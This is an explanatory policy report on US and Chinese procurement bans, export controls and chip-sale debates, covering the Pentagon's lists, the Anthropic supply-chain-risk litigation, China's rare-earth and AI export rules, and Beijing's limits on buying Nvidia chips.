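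The lobbying ban quickly made other companies avoid Alibaba. Lobbying firms in Washington have many clients that sell to the Pentagon, and those clients would have lost their contracts if the firms had kept Alibaba. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). The law does not forbid lobbying for Alibaba, but it had much the same effect for a few days in the summer.

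In early July the two sides agreed to suspend the lobbying ban for Alibaba while the judge considered whether it was constitutional. Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reports that on 26 October she granted a preliminary injunction, which bars the Pentagon from enforcing the ban against companies whose lobbyists work for Alibaba. Alibaba remains on the list, and the ban on Pentagon contracts with it still applies.

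### DeepSeek and Section 1532

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act gave the Pentagon 30 days from December 2025 to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The term means any AI from DeepSeek, from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, or from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Contractors may not use this AI in their work on a Pentagon contract, though they may use it for other customers. The ban applies even if a contractor runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own computers and sends no data to China.

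Many other Chinese developers fall into a second category, "covered artificial intelligence companies". These include AI companies on the 1260H List, those on the US government's combined list of restricted foreign parties, which includes the Entity List, and any legally based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says Section 1532 bans their systems too. But the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, only requires the defence secretary to consider issuing guidance that bans those that pose a security risk. Contractors must stop using them on Pentagon work only if the secretary issues that guidance, so without it Section 1532 bans DeepSeek's models but not Alibaba's.

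The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or "mission critical functions". The Pentagon can therefore still test what DeepSeek's models can do. The exception for "mission critical functions" is broad enough to allow ordinary use too, provided the secretary takes steps to reduce the risk. Another section of the same act requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

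Section 1532 also leaves some uncertainty about what counts as a DeepSeek model. It covers successors to DeepSeek's AI, but it doesn't mention models that another company makes by retraining DeepSeek's published weights. A contractor that buys such a model from an American supplier may not know that it is based on DeepSeek's.

### The coming ban on Chinese chips

From December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act will ban every federal agency from buying electronic products and services that contain chips from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Because the law names the three companies, removing CXMT and YMTC from the 1260H List would not exempt them.

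Section 5949 has no general exemption for components, so it could be harder to comply with than Section 805. SMIC makes many cheap chips that control power, sensors and displays, and a company that sells servers to a federal agency may not know who made every chip on a circuit board. Congress gave companies five years to find out and change suppliers. Contractors can rely on certificates from their suppliers, but each supplier then has to check its own parts. Agencies don't have to remove equipment they already own.

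For China's chipmakers, losing sales to American agencies matters less than the ban's effect on manufacturers that sell the same product to both government and private buyers. A server maker would often rather use one approved memory chip in all its machines than run a separate production line for the government. The ban could therefore reduce sales of Chinese memory to private buyers, although the three companies would still have a large market in China.

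### Conditions on American models

Washington also uses its purchases to influence American AI developers. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these principles, the supplier must pay for its removal. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents on how their models work and how people may use them.

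The 2026 defence act adds technical conditions for the AI the Pentagon buys. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires security standards and a common system for assessing models before and after purchase, covering performance, testing, security and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. A developer that wants Pentagon contracts will have to meet these standards even though no American law imposes them on all developers.

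On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could no longer forbid military uses that the law allows. Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, refused to accept the clause in full.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, given the consequences of a mistake. It also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon did not want a supplier's terms to restrict lawful military operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February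 but said other suppliers had never raised them.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

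A few days later the Pentagon issued formal designations against Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power over the technology they buy. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals (Mayer Brown, 2026). Mayer Brown, a law firm, warned defence contractors at the time that their customers might tell them to stop using Claude on affected contracts.

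Private companies grew cautious, much as they had with Chinese suppliers. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these estimates in court.

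### The August ruling against the Pentagon

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies partly on the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks. She found no evidence that Anthropic, which had openly refused a contract term, would secretly damage its own product.

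The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It dropped that claim because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

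Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon weakened its own case on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, when the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government also admitted that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, provided it followed the ordinary rules.

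Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The uncertainty Thayer describes is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

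### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and that he had stayed within his authority under the act and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

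The wording of the 2018 act probably helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, while Section 3252 covers only the risk that an adversary may do so. The two courts also differed in how willing they were to question the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had treated that kind of unpredictability as common to all such models, and so not a reason to single out Anthropic.

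Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic's conduct didn't meet the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The technology industry association CCIA also objected to the ruling, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. The concern is reasonable. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to treat Claude as a potential risk. The Pentagon could use the same argument against any AI supplier that refuses its terms.

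On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The 2018 act allows the government to act before giving notice when national security urgently requires it. But in August, in Hesai's case, a different panel of the same court told the Pentagon that a general appeal to national security did not excuse skipping notice.

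As of late November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. In a separate ruling, Lin rejected the wider measures, including the order for contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

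## How China uses export licences and purchasing rules

Several companies have challenged the Pentagon's lists in court and won at least part of their case. Such challenges are much harder under China's export control system. If MOFCOM refuses an export licence, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but the Export Control Law makes the result final, so the exporter can't then go to court. MOFCOM publishes its export rules, but Beijing is less open about which chips Chinese companies may buy, and much of what outsiders know about this comes from press reports.

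### The law and its lists

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. It covers weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. A powerful magnet, for example, can go into a wind turbine or a missile. The State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed regulations on dual-use items in December 2024.

MOFCOM keeps a list of dual-use items that need an export licence and adds to it by announcement. It also keeps a list of foreign parties to which nobody may export Chinese dual-use items unless MOFCOM makes an exception. English translations often call both lists the "export control list". MOFCOM can also put buyers on a watch list if it can't verify who is using Chinese goods and for what. China had not published any names from the watch list when the law firm White & Case described the system in *China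 imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* in October 2025. In February 2026, MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on the watch list, including the carmaker Subaru.

The law also lets China take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security. Article 49 of the 2024 regulations lets MOFCOM control some trade between foreign countries, much as BIS controls reexports of American chips. According to White & Case, MOFCOM first used this power on 9 October 2025, in its new rules on rare earths.

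### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

MOFCOM had required licences for seven rare earths since April 2025. They include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Slow approvals delayed several European manufacturers, according to the law firm CMS in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. The licences covered only goods leaving China, so a German company that had already imported a magnet didn't need a second Chinese licence to sell it to an American customer.

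The October rules in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required companies outside mainland China, including those in Taiwan, to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain rare-earth metals, magnets and "targets" from one foreign country to another. Targets are pieces of metal that chip factories use to coat silicon wafers with very thin films.

A product needed a licence if it came from China. On White & Case's reading, it also needed one if a foreign factory had made it with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the metal came from another country. The broadest part of the notice required a licence for foreign-made magnets, targets and components containing these magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

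A Japanese company selling a $200 motor with 30 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would have needed Beijing's permission to ship the motor to a factory in Texas, because the dysprosium makes up 0.15% of the motor's value. American export law has a similar test for foreign goods with American parts, but the usual threshold is 25%.

Because the threshold is a share of value, a small part can reach it more easily than a large machine can. A $100 million chipmaking machine would have to contain $100,000 of Chinese rare earths to reach it, while a $2,000 replacement motor for the same machine would need only $2 worth.

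MOFCOM can't easily inspect a motor factory in Japan, so it planned to make each seller give the next buyer a declaration stating what percentage of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths and warning that further exports needed a licence. A company that ignored the rule might have gone unpunished for a while, but it would have risked losing its supplies from China.

MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign armed forces and for any military use. It would also refuse buyers on its lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by them. White & Case call this a direct response to the rule on half-owned companies that BIS had introduced just over a week earlier.

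### How the rules treated chips and AI

The notice had a separate clause for advanced chips. MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials needed to make them. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips with processes far more advanced than 14 nanometres, so the clause would have given Beijing a say over some of the materials in the American AI supply chain.

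The newsletter Geopolitechs points out that these thresholds are almost identical to the ones BIS uses against China. MOFCOM clearly borrowed from the American rules, though the American threshold for the most common type of layered memory was different, at 128 layers.

MOFCOM would also decide case by case on exports for research on AI with potential military uses. This category is vague, since a language model that can write software for a bank can also do so for an army. It also overlaps with another part of the notice, under which MOFCOM would normally refuse exports that could improve a country's military potential. MOFCOM could therefore have cited the notice to either approve or refuse supplies for the same project.

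Law firms also disagreed about which goods the notice covered. Squire Patton Boggs read the chip and AI clause as applying to everything under Chinese export control, which would include gallium and graphite as well as rare earths. White & Case thought the part on half-owned subsidiaries applied only to items the notice itself mentioned.

Several other MOFCOM notices issued the same day added five more rare earths, some lithium batteries, graphite products and artificial diamonds to the list, and restricted the export of technology for mining and processing rare earths. A MOFCOM spokesperson said that foreign military use of Chinese rare earths had harmed international peace and efforts against weapons proliferation, according to the state newspaper China Daily.

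### What is in force now

The licence requirement for foreign-made products was due to start on 1 December 2025, but it has never taken effect because China suspended the October rules a few weeks earlier under its deal with Washington. Nobody knows how strictly MOFCOM would have enforced the 0.1% threshold or whether foreign companies would have complied.

On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months and gave no further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, the same day as the American suspension of the affiliates rule does.

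China has also suspended an older ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It introduced the ban in December 2024, suspended it a year later and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The notice that introduced the ban also prohibits dual-use exports to the American military, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China never suspended that part.

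| Chinese export control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for foreign-made products with Chinese rare earths, and special review of chip and AI uses (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on five more rare earths and some battery, graphite and diamond products (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
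| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Limits on exporting 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (October 2026) | Draft, but exporters must already register |

The April 2025 licences give Beijing a good deal of influence even while the rest of the controls are on hold. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, stresses that exporters still need permission for each sale of the seven rare earths. MOFCOM can put pressure on foreign manufacturers by taking longer over their suppliers' applications, without announcing a new rule or breaking the agreement with Washington.

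### Controls on exporting AI technology

China controls most exports of AI technology through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies issued under its foreign trade law. To export a restricted technology, a company needs Beijing's approval in principle before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and a licence after it signs the contract. The government can therefore stop a deal before the two sides agree on a price.

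TikTok is the best-known case. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its catalogue of restricted exports. TikTok depends on an AI system of this kind to choose which videos to show each user. ByteDance therefore needed Beijing's permission to transfer the system to an American buyer. It still needed that permission after Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned.

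An entry in a Chinese technology catalogue helped to delay the sale of TikTok's American business for more than five years and shaped its terms. The two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, and Chinese officials said it would include a licence for the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company, which retrains the recommendation system on data from American users.

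The October 2026 draft would apply this kind of control to many more AI technologies. Even before MOFCOM issues a final version, the registration requirement gives officials information about which Chinese AI technologies foreign companies want.

### A price advantage for domestic products

Beijing's policy on what China buys is harder to follow, because it combines published rules with private instructions to companies.

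| Measure | Who has to follow it | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 20% price advantage for domestic products | Government bodies | Published notice |
| "Secure and reliable" processors and operating systems | Government offices | Published standards and lists |
| Approved list with Chinese AI chips | Government bodies | Press reports |
| No foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | Data centres with state money | Press reports |
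| Permission to buy Nvidia chips | Individual companies | Press reports |
| 80% domestic technology in a national data-centre network | Mainly state telecoms companies | Press reports of a draft |

The clearest published rule is a State Council notice that took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhou (2025), in *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”*, explains that when domestic and foreign products compete for a government contract, officials deduct 20% from the domestic price before comparing the bids. If a Chinese server costs 120,000 yuan and a foreign one costs 100,000, officials treat the Chinese server as if it cost 96,000, so it wins, though the government still pays the full 120,000. A domestic product keeps the price advantage as long as it costs less than 25% more than the foreign one.

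A product counts as domestic if the company makes it in China, whoever owns the company. An American manufacturer with a factory in Shanghai gets the same advantage as a Chinese one. Relabelling or repackaging an imported product isn't enough, and Zhou says simple assembly isn't either. The Finance Ministry also plans to require a minimum share of Chinese components, and for some products it will require key parts to come from China. It has up to five years to set these standards. Until then, a product that goes through real manufacturing in China generally counts as domestic, whatever parts it contains.

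Under these rules, a server that a Chinese factory builds around imported Nvidia chips may qualify as domestic for now if the factory does enough of the work, but a chip that a Chinese company designs and has made in Taiwan does not. If a supplier offers several products together and domestic products make up at least 80% of their total cost, the whole bid gets the 20% deduction, so a supplier could include some foreign chips in a large order and get the deduction on those too.

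The notice also applies only to government bodies and publicly funded institutions such as universities, not to private companies like Alibaba. Government procurement law generally doesn't cover state-owned companies such as China Mobile either, and they buy far more AI hardware than a ministry does.

### Approved hardware and state-funded data centres

Since December 2023, purchasing standards have required many Chinese government offices to specify processors and operating systems that have passed a "secure and reliable" assessment. A state testing centre publishes the results, and the first lists contained only Chinese products. The rules were aimed at ordinary computers and servers, where the main foreign suppliers are Intel, AMD and Microsoft.

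In December 2025, press reports said the Chinese government had added AI processors from Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon to a procurement list for the first time. The government did not publish the list, so outsiders can't check which chips are on it or how strictly officials apply it.

A month earlier, news agencies reported that Chinese regulators had gone much further and told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Many Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could affect a large part of the market. But the government has never published it as a rule, and companies have to ask an official whether their projects are exempt.

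Leaving such guidance unpublished lets Beijing relax the policy when chips are scarce without admitting to a change, and gives trading partners less to complain about. It also makes planning very difficult for suppliers. Nvidia can calculate whether a chip falls under an American performance limit, but it has no comparable way to predict whether China will let the chip in.

### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

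Beijing's resistance to Nvidia became public in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Washington had recently said it would allow sales of the chip again. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors", hidden means of accessing or controlling them. Over the following weeks, the press reported that officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

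The same thing happened with the more powerful H200. American licences became possible in January 2026, but in May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had earned no revenue from the chip in China and didn't know whether Beijing would allow imports.

In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many chips it needed and why. Officials were still deciding the total, which might be under 200,000. The newspaper was relaying a report by the technology news site The Information, which relied on two unnamed people. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy commented only in general terms.

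Two hundred thousand H200s is not a large number for a country of China's size. The Straits Times reports that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Based on the TPP of the B200, a Blackwell chip, China's H200s together would have less than a quarter of that data centre's processing power.

According to the same report, Beijing held back because it worried that American chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers and because, it said, the chips could pose a cybersecurity risk. But Chinese AI developers badly needed computing power. Asking each company to justify its order lets officials help the developers that need Nvidia chips most while keeping other buyers for Huawei. It also makes a developer's access to computing power depend partly on its relationship with the government.

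The policy seems to have helped Chinese suppliers. In *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic chips. It is hard to say how much of this shift Beijing caused, since American restrictions had also made Nvidia an unreliable supplier.

In September, the government signalled that it might let some companies buy another new Nvidia chip, built for high-end professional computers, as Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. Sales of the H200 remained stalled. The estimated 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong in November were about three times the total officials had reportedly been considering in July. By then, American buyers and Chinese developers could see that the wait for Beijing's approval, and not only Washington's, was delaying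 these sales.

### The $295 billion data-centre plan

Limiting Nvidia's sales only works for China if its own companies can fill the gap. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The network would link the country's scattered data centres into a single grid by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was leading the work.

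Under the draft, domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. Constantin says this would effectively squeeze out Nvidia and AMD. That is probably right for most of the network, though the remaining 20% could include some foreign chips. How many would depend on how officials measured the 80%. If they counted all equipment by cost, for example, Chinese cables, switches and storage would count towards the 80%, and a data centre could still buy a fair number of Nvidia chips.

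Chip supply may be a bigger obstacle to the data center grid than money. James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that China might not make enough chips to meet the 2028 date. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is a good reason for that doubt.

The government has since confirmed the network but not the 2 trillion yuan or the 80% share, which still come only from the June press reports. On 18 June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said construction was speeding up and that market forces would play "a decisive role", according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). Li gave neither a budget nor a target for domestic technology. In October, a national plan for 2026 to 2030 again called for faster work on the network, the business news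 outlet Yicai reported.

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June, up 177% in a year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The figure is hard to compare with American ones because it doesn't show how precise the calculations are or how much of the capacity companies use.

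Unused data-centre capacity has been a problem in China. Local governments built many data centres on their own, often far from the companies that needed them. A manager at a hub in Zhengzhou, which runs tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips, told the state news agency Xinhua in July that sharing work between sites had raised the use of the network's resources from under 50% to full load. The company is describing its own project, but its account explains why Beijing cares so much about connecting data centres as well as building them. Xinhua also reported that a national monitoring platform now covers about 70% of the country's AI computing resources. The government could eventually use the platform to learn a lot about who is using advanced chips in China, while Washington has struggled to find out who is using American chips abroad.

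### The measures of 22 June 2026

Beijing has also begun to use its purchasing power against American companies. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to the 1260H List, two Chinese ministries announced measures against 56 American companies and business units.

MOFCOM put ten of them on its list of barred parties:

- the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones
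- the defence and aerospace suppliers Aveox, IMSAR, Jaia Robotics, Ball Aerospace, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services
- the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth

China's ban required exporters to immediately stop sending dual-use items to Teal Drones and the other targeted entities. The ban also covers people and companies in other countries, according to the notice translated in Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). For example, a South Korean distributor that sells controlled magnets from China to Teal Drones breaks Chinese law. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can still approve an export that is "genuinely necessary".

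The Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. They include parts of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Boeing, as well as Shield AI, which develops AI for military aircraft. The ministry gave no reason, according to Fortune's *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat response* (2026). Three days later, MOFCOM (2026) said both measures were a response to the 1260H List and described all the companies as "military-related".

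Products from American-invested companies in China are exempt. Teledyne, one of the few affected companies with significant civilian business, can't sell a Chinese ministry a thermal camera it makes in the United States, but the ministry could buy the same camera if Teledyne made it in China. The exemption protects Chinese jobs and, like the 20% price advantage, gives foreign companies a reason to manufacture locally.

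### Why analysts called the response symbolic

Most of the 56 companies had little business in China to lose. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, so Lockheed Martin already could not sell fighter jets to Beijing. Several were already under Chinese sanctions for selling weapons to Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the effect would be "quite symbolic".

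The export ban could do more damage than the purchasing ban, because American drone makers and defence suppliers use parts that contain Chinese rare earths. But China had already prohibited dual-use exports to the American military, so these companies had good reason to look for other suppliers before June. According to Geopolitechs, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth were already very unlikely to get Chinese raw materials or processing technology.

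China could have chosen targets that would suffer more. The Pentagon had listed some of China's largest consumer technology companies, and an equivalent response would have barred Apple or Microsoft from Chinese government contracts. Arnold & Porter suggest that China kept to defence and rare earths to avoid a serious escalation.

Still, the response was stronger than some observers had expected. Geopolitechs had put the chance of retaliation at only about 30%. When the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025, China protested but took no visible action. It may have acted this time because the Pentagon's ban on contracts with listed companies was due to start eight days later.

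This was the first time China had used a procurement ban against American companies. The ban applies to government buyers across China, from central ministries to local authorities, while the Pentagon's similar ban applies to one department. The Pentagon's ban is stricter in one respect, because it has no exemption for products that a listed company makes in the United States. Global Trade Alert (2026), a database of trade measures, lists the Chinese ban as in force with no end date.

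Geopolitechs reads the ban as a warning to American companies outside the defence industry, many of which sell to the Chinese government. A precedent from 2025 gives them reason to take it seriously. After the European Union shut Chinese companies out of large public contracts for medical devices, Beijing restricted its own purchases of European devices. European manufacturers sold to Chinese hospitals, and only those that made their products in China kept full access.

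## The argument in Washington: deny chips to China or sell them widely

While Beijing decides whether to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Washington is still arguing about whether Nvidia should sell them to China at all. The argument doesn't follow party lines. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door "must be slammed shut" if China was getting advanced chips. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting national security at risk for profit, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang and several of Trump's advisers think selling chips widely is the better way to keep America ahead.

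### The case for denial

People who want to deny China advanced chips usually reason as follows:

1. Developers need a great deal of compute to build and run the most capable AI.
2. China can't make enough advanced chips for itself and won't be able to for years.
3. The United States and its allies can therefore keep Chinese developers behind by withholding chips and the machines that make them.
4. A large lead would give the United States a military advantage and more time to make AI safe.
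5. So the United States should withhold the chips and machines.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, explains why clever engineering can't easily make up for a shortage of chips. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, which also need chips. A company with more chips can try more ideas, and its advantage grows as AI models do more of the research.

Supporters of chip controls often describe the benefit as a lead in time. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. If the compute behind the leading models grows fivefold a year, roughly its recent rate, a developer with a tenth as much is about 1.4 years behind (log 10 ÷ log 5). Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington closes the gaps in its controls.

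These estimates assume that compute is the main constraint on Chinese developers. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at only "several months" or more, even though the United States already had far more compute. It blames the small lead on smuggled chips, rented chips and "distillation", in which a developer collects an American model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Distillation is much cheaper than developing a model from scratch, so if it is a large part of the reason, stricter chip controls would produce a smaller lead than estimated. Anthropic replies that even distillation takes a certain amount of compute.

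The boldest military claim comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in a June 2026 essay compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's paper gives more modest examples. It says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also describes a hypothetical in which a Chinese developer was the first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks.

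The safety argument is that a country far ahead can go more slowly without losing its lead. Anthropic expects developers in a close race to release models sooner and take fewer precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Developers would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend.

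Export controls also don't need China's consent. BIS can refuse a licence on its own, whereas a treaty limiting AI would need Beijing's signature and a way to check compliance. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei was blunter in January 2026, telling Axios, "We really can cut off the supply chain" (Mishra, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*).

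Washington needs its allies, though. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, complained in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China the tools, parts and servicing it needs to make more chips.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic believes talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Critics in China accuse Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

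Some Americans are unconvinced too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model leads to military dominance when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Anthropic's paper addresses this question by arguing that advanced AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in models spreads to other fields.

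Bauschard also raises the harder question of how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be defenceless in two years has a reason to act before then, and nearly all of America's AI chips are made in Taiwan.

### The case for selling

The argument for selling chips widely, including to China, goes roughly like this:

1. The country whose chips and software most developers use will have the most influence over AI.
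2. Developers who have built their systems on American chips find it expensive to switch.
3. Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and their money and experience will help Huawei compete in other countries.
4. So the United States should sell chips to China too, while keeping the best ones for its own companies.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that the country should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than anyone else. The day before the hearing, EconoTimes reported his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (*NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

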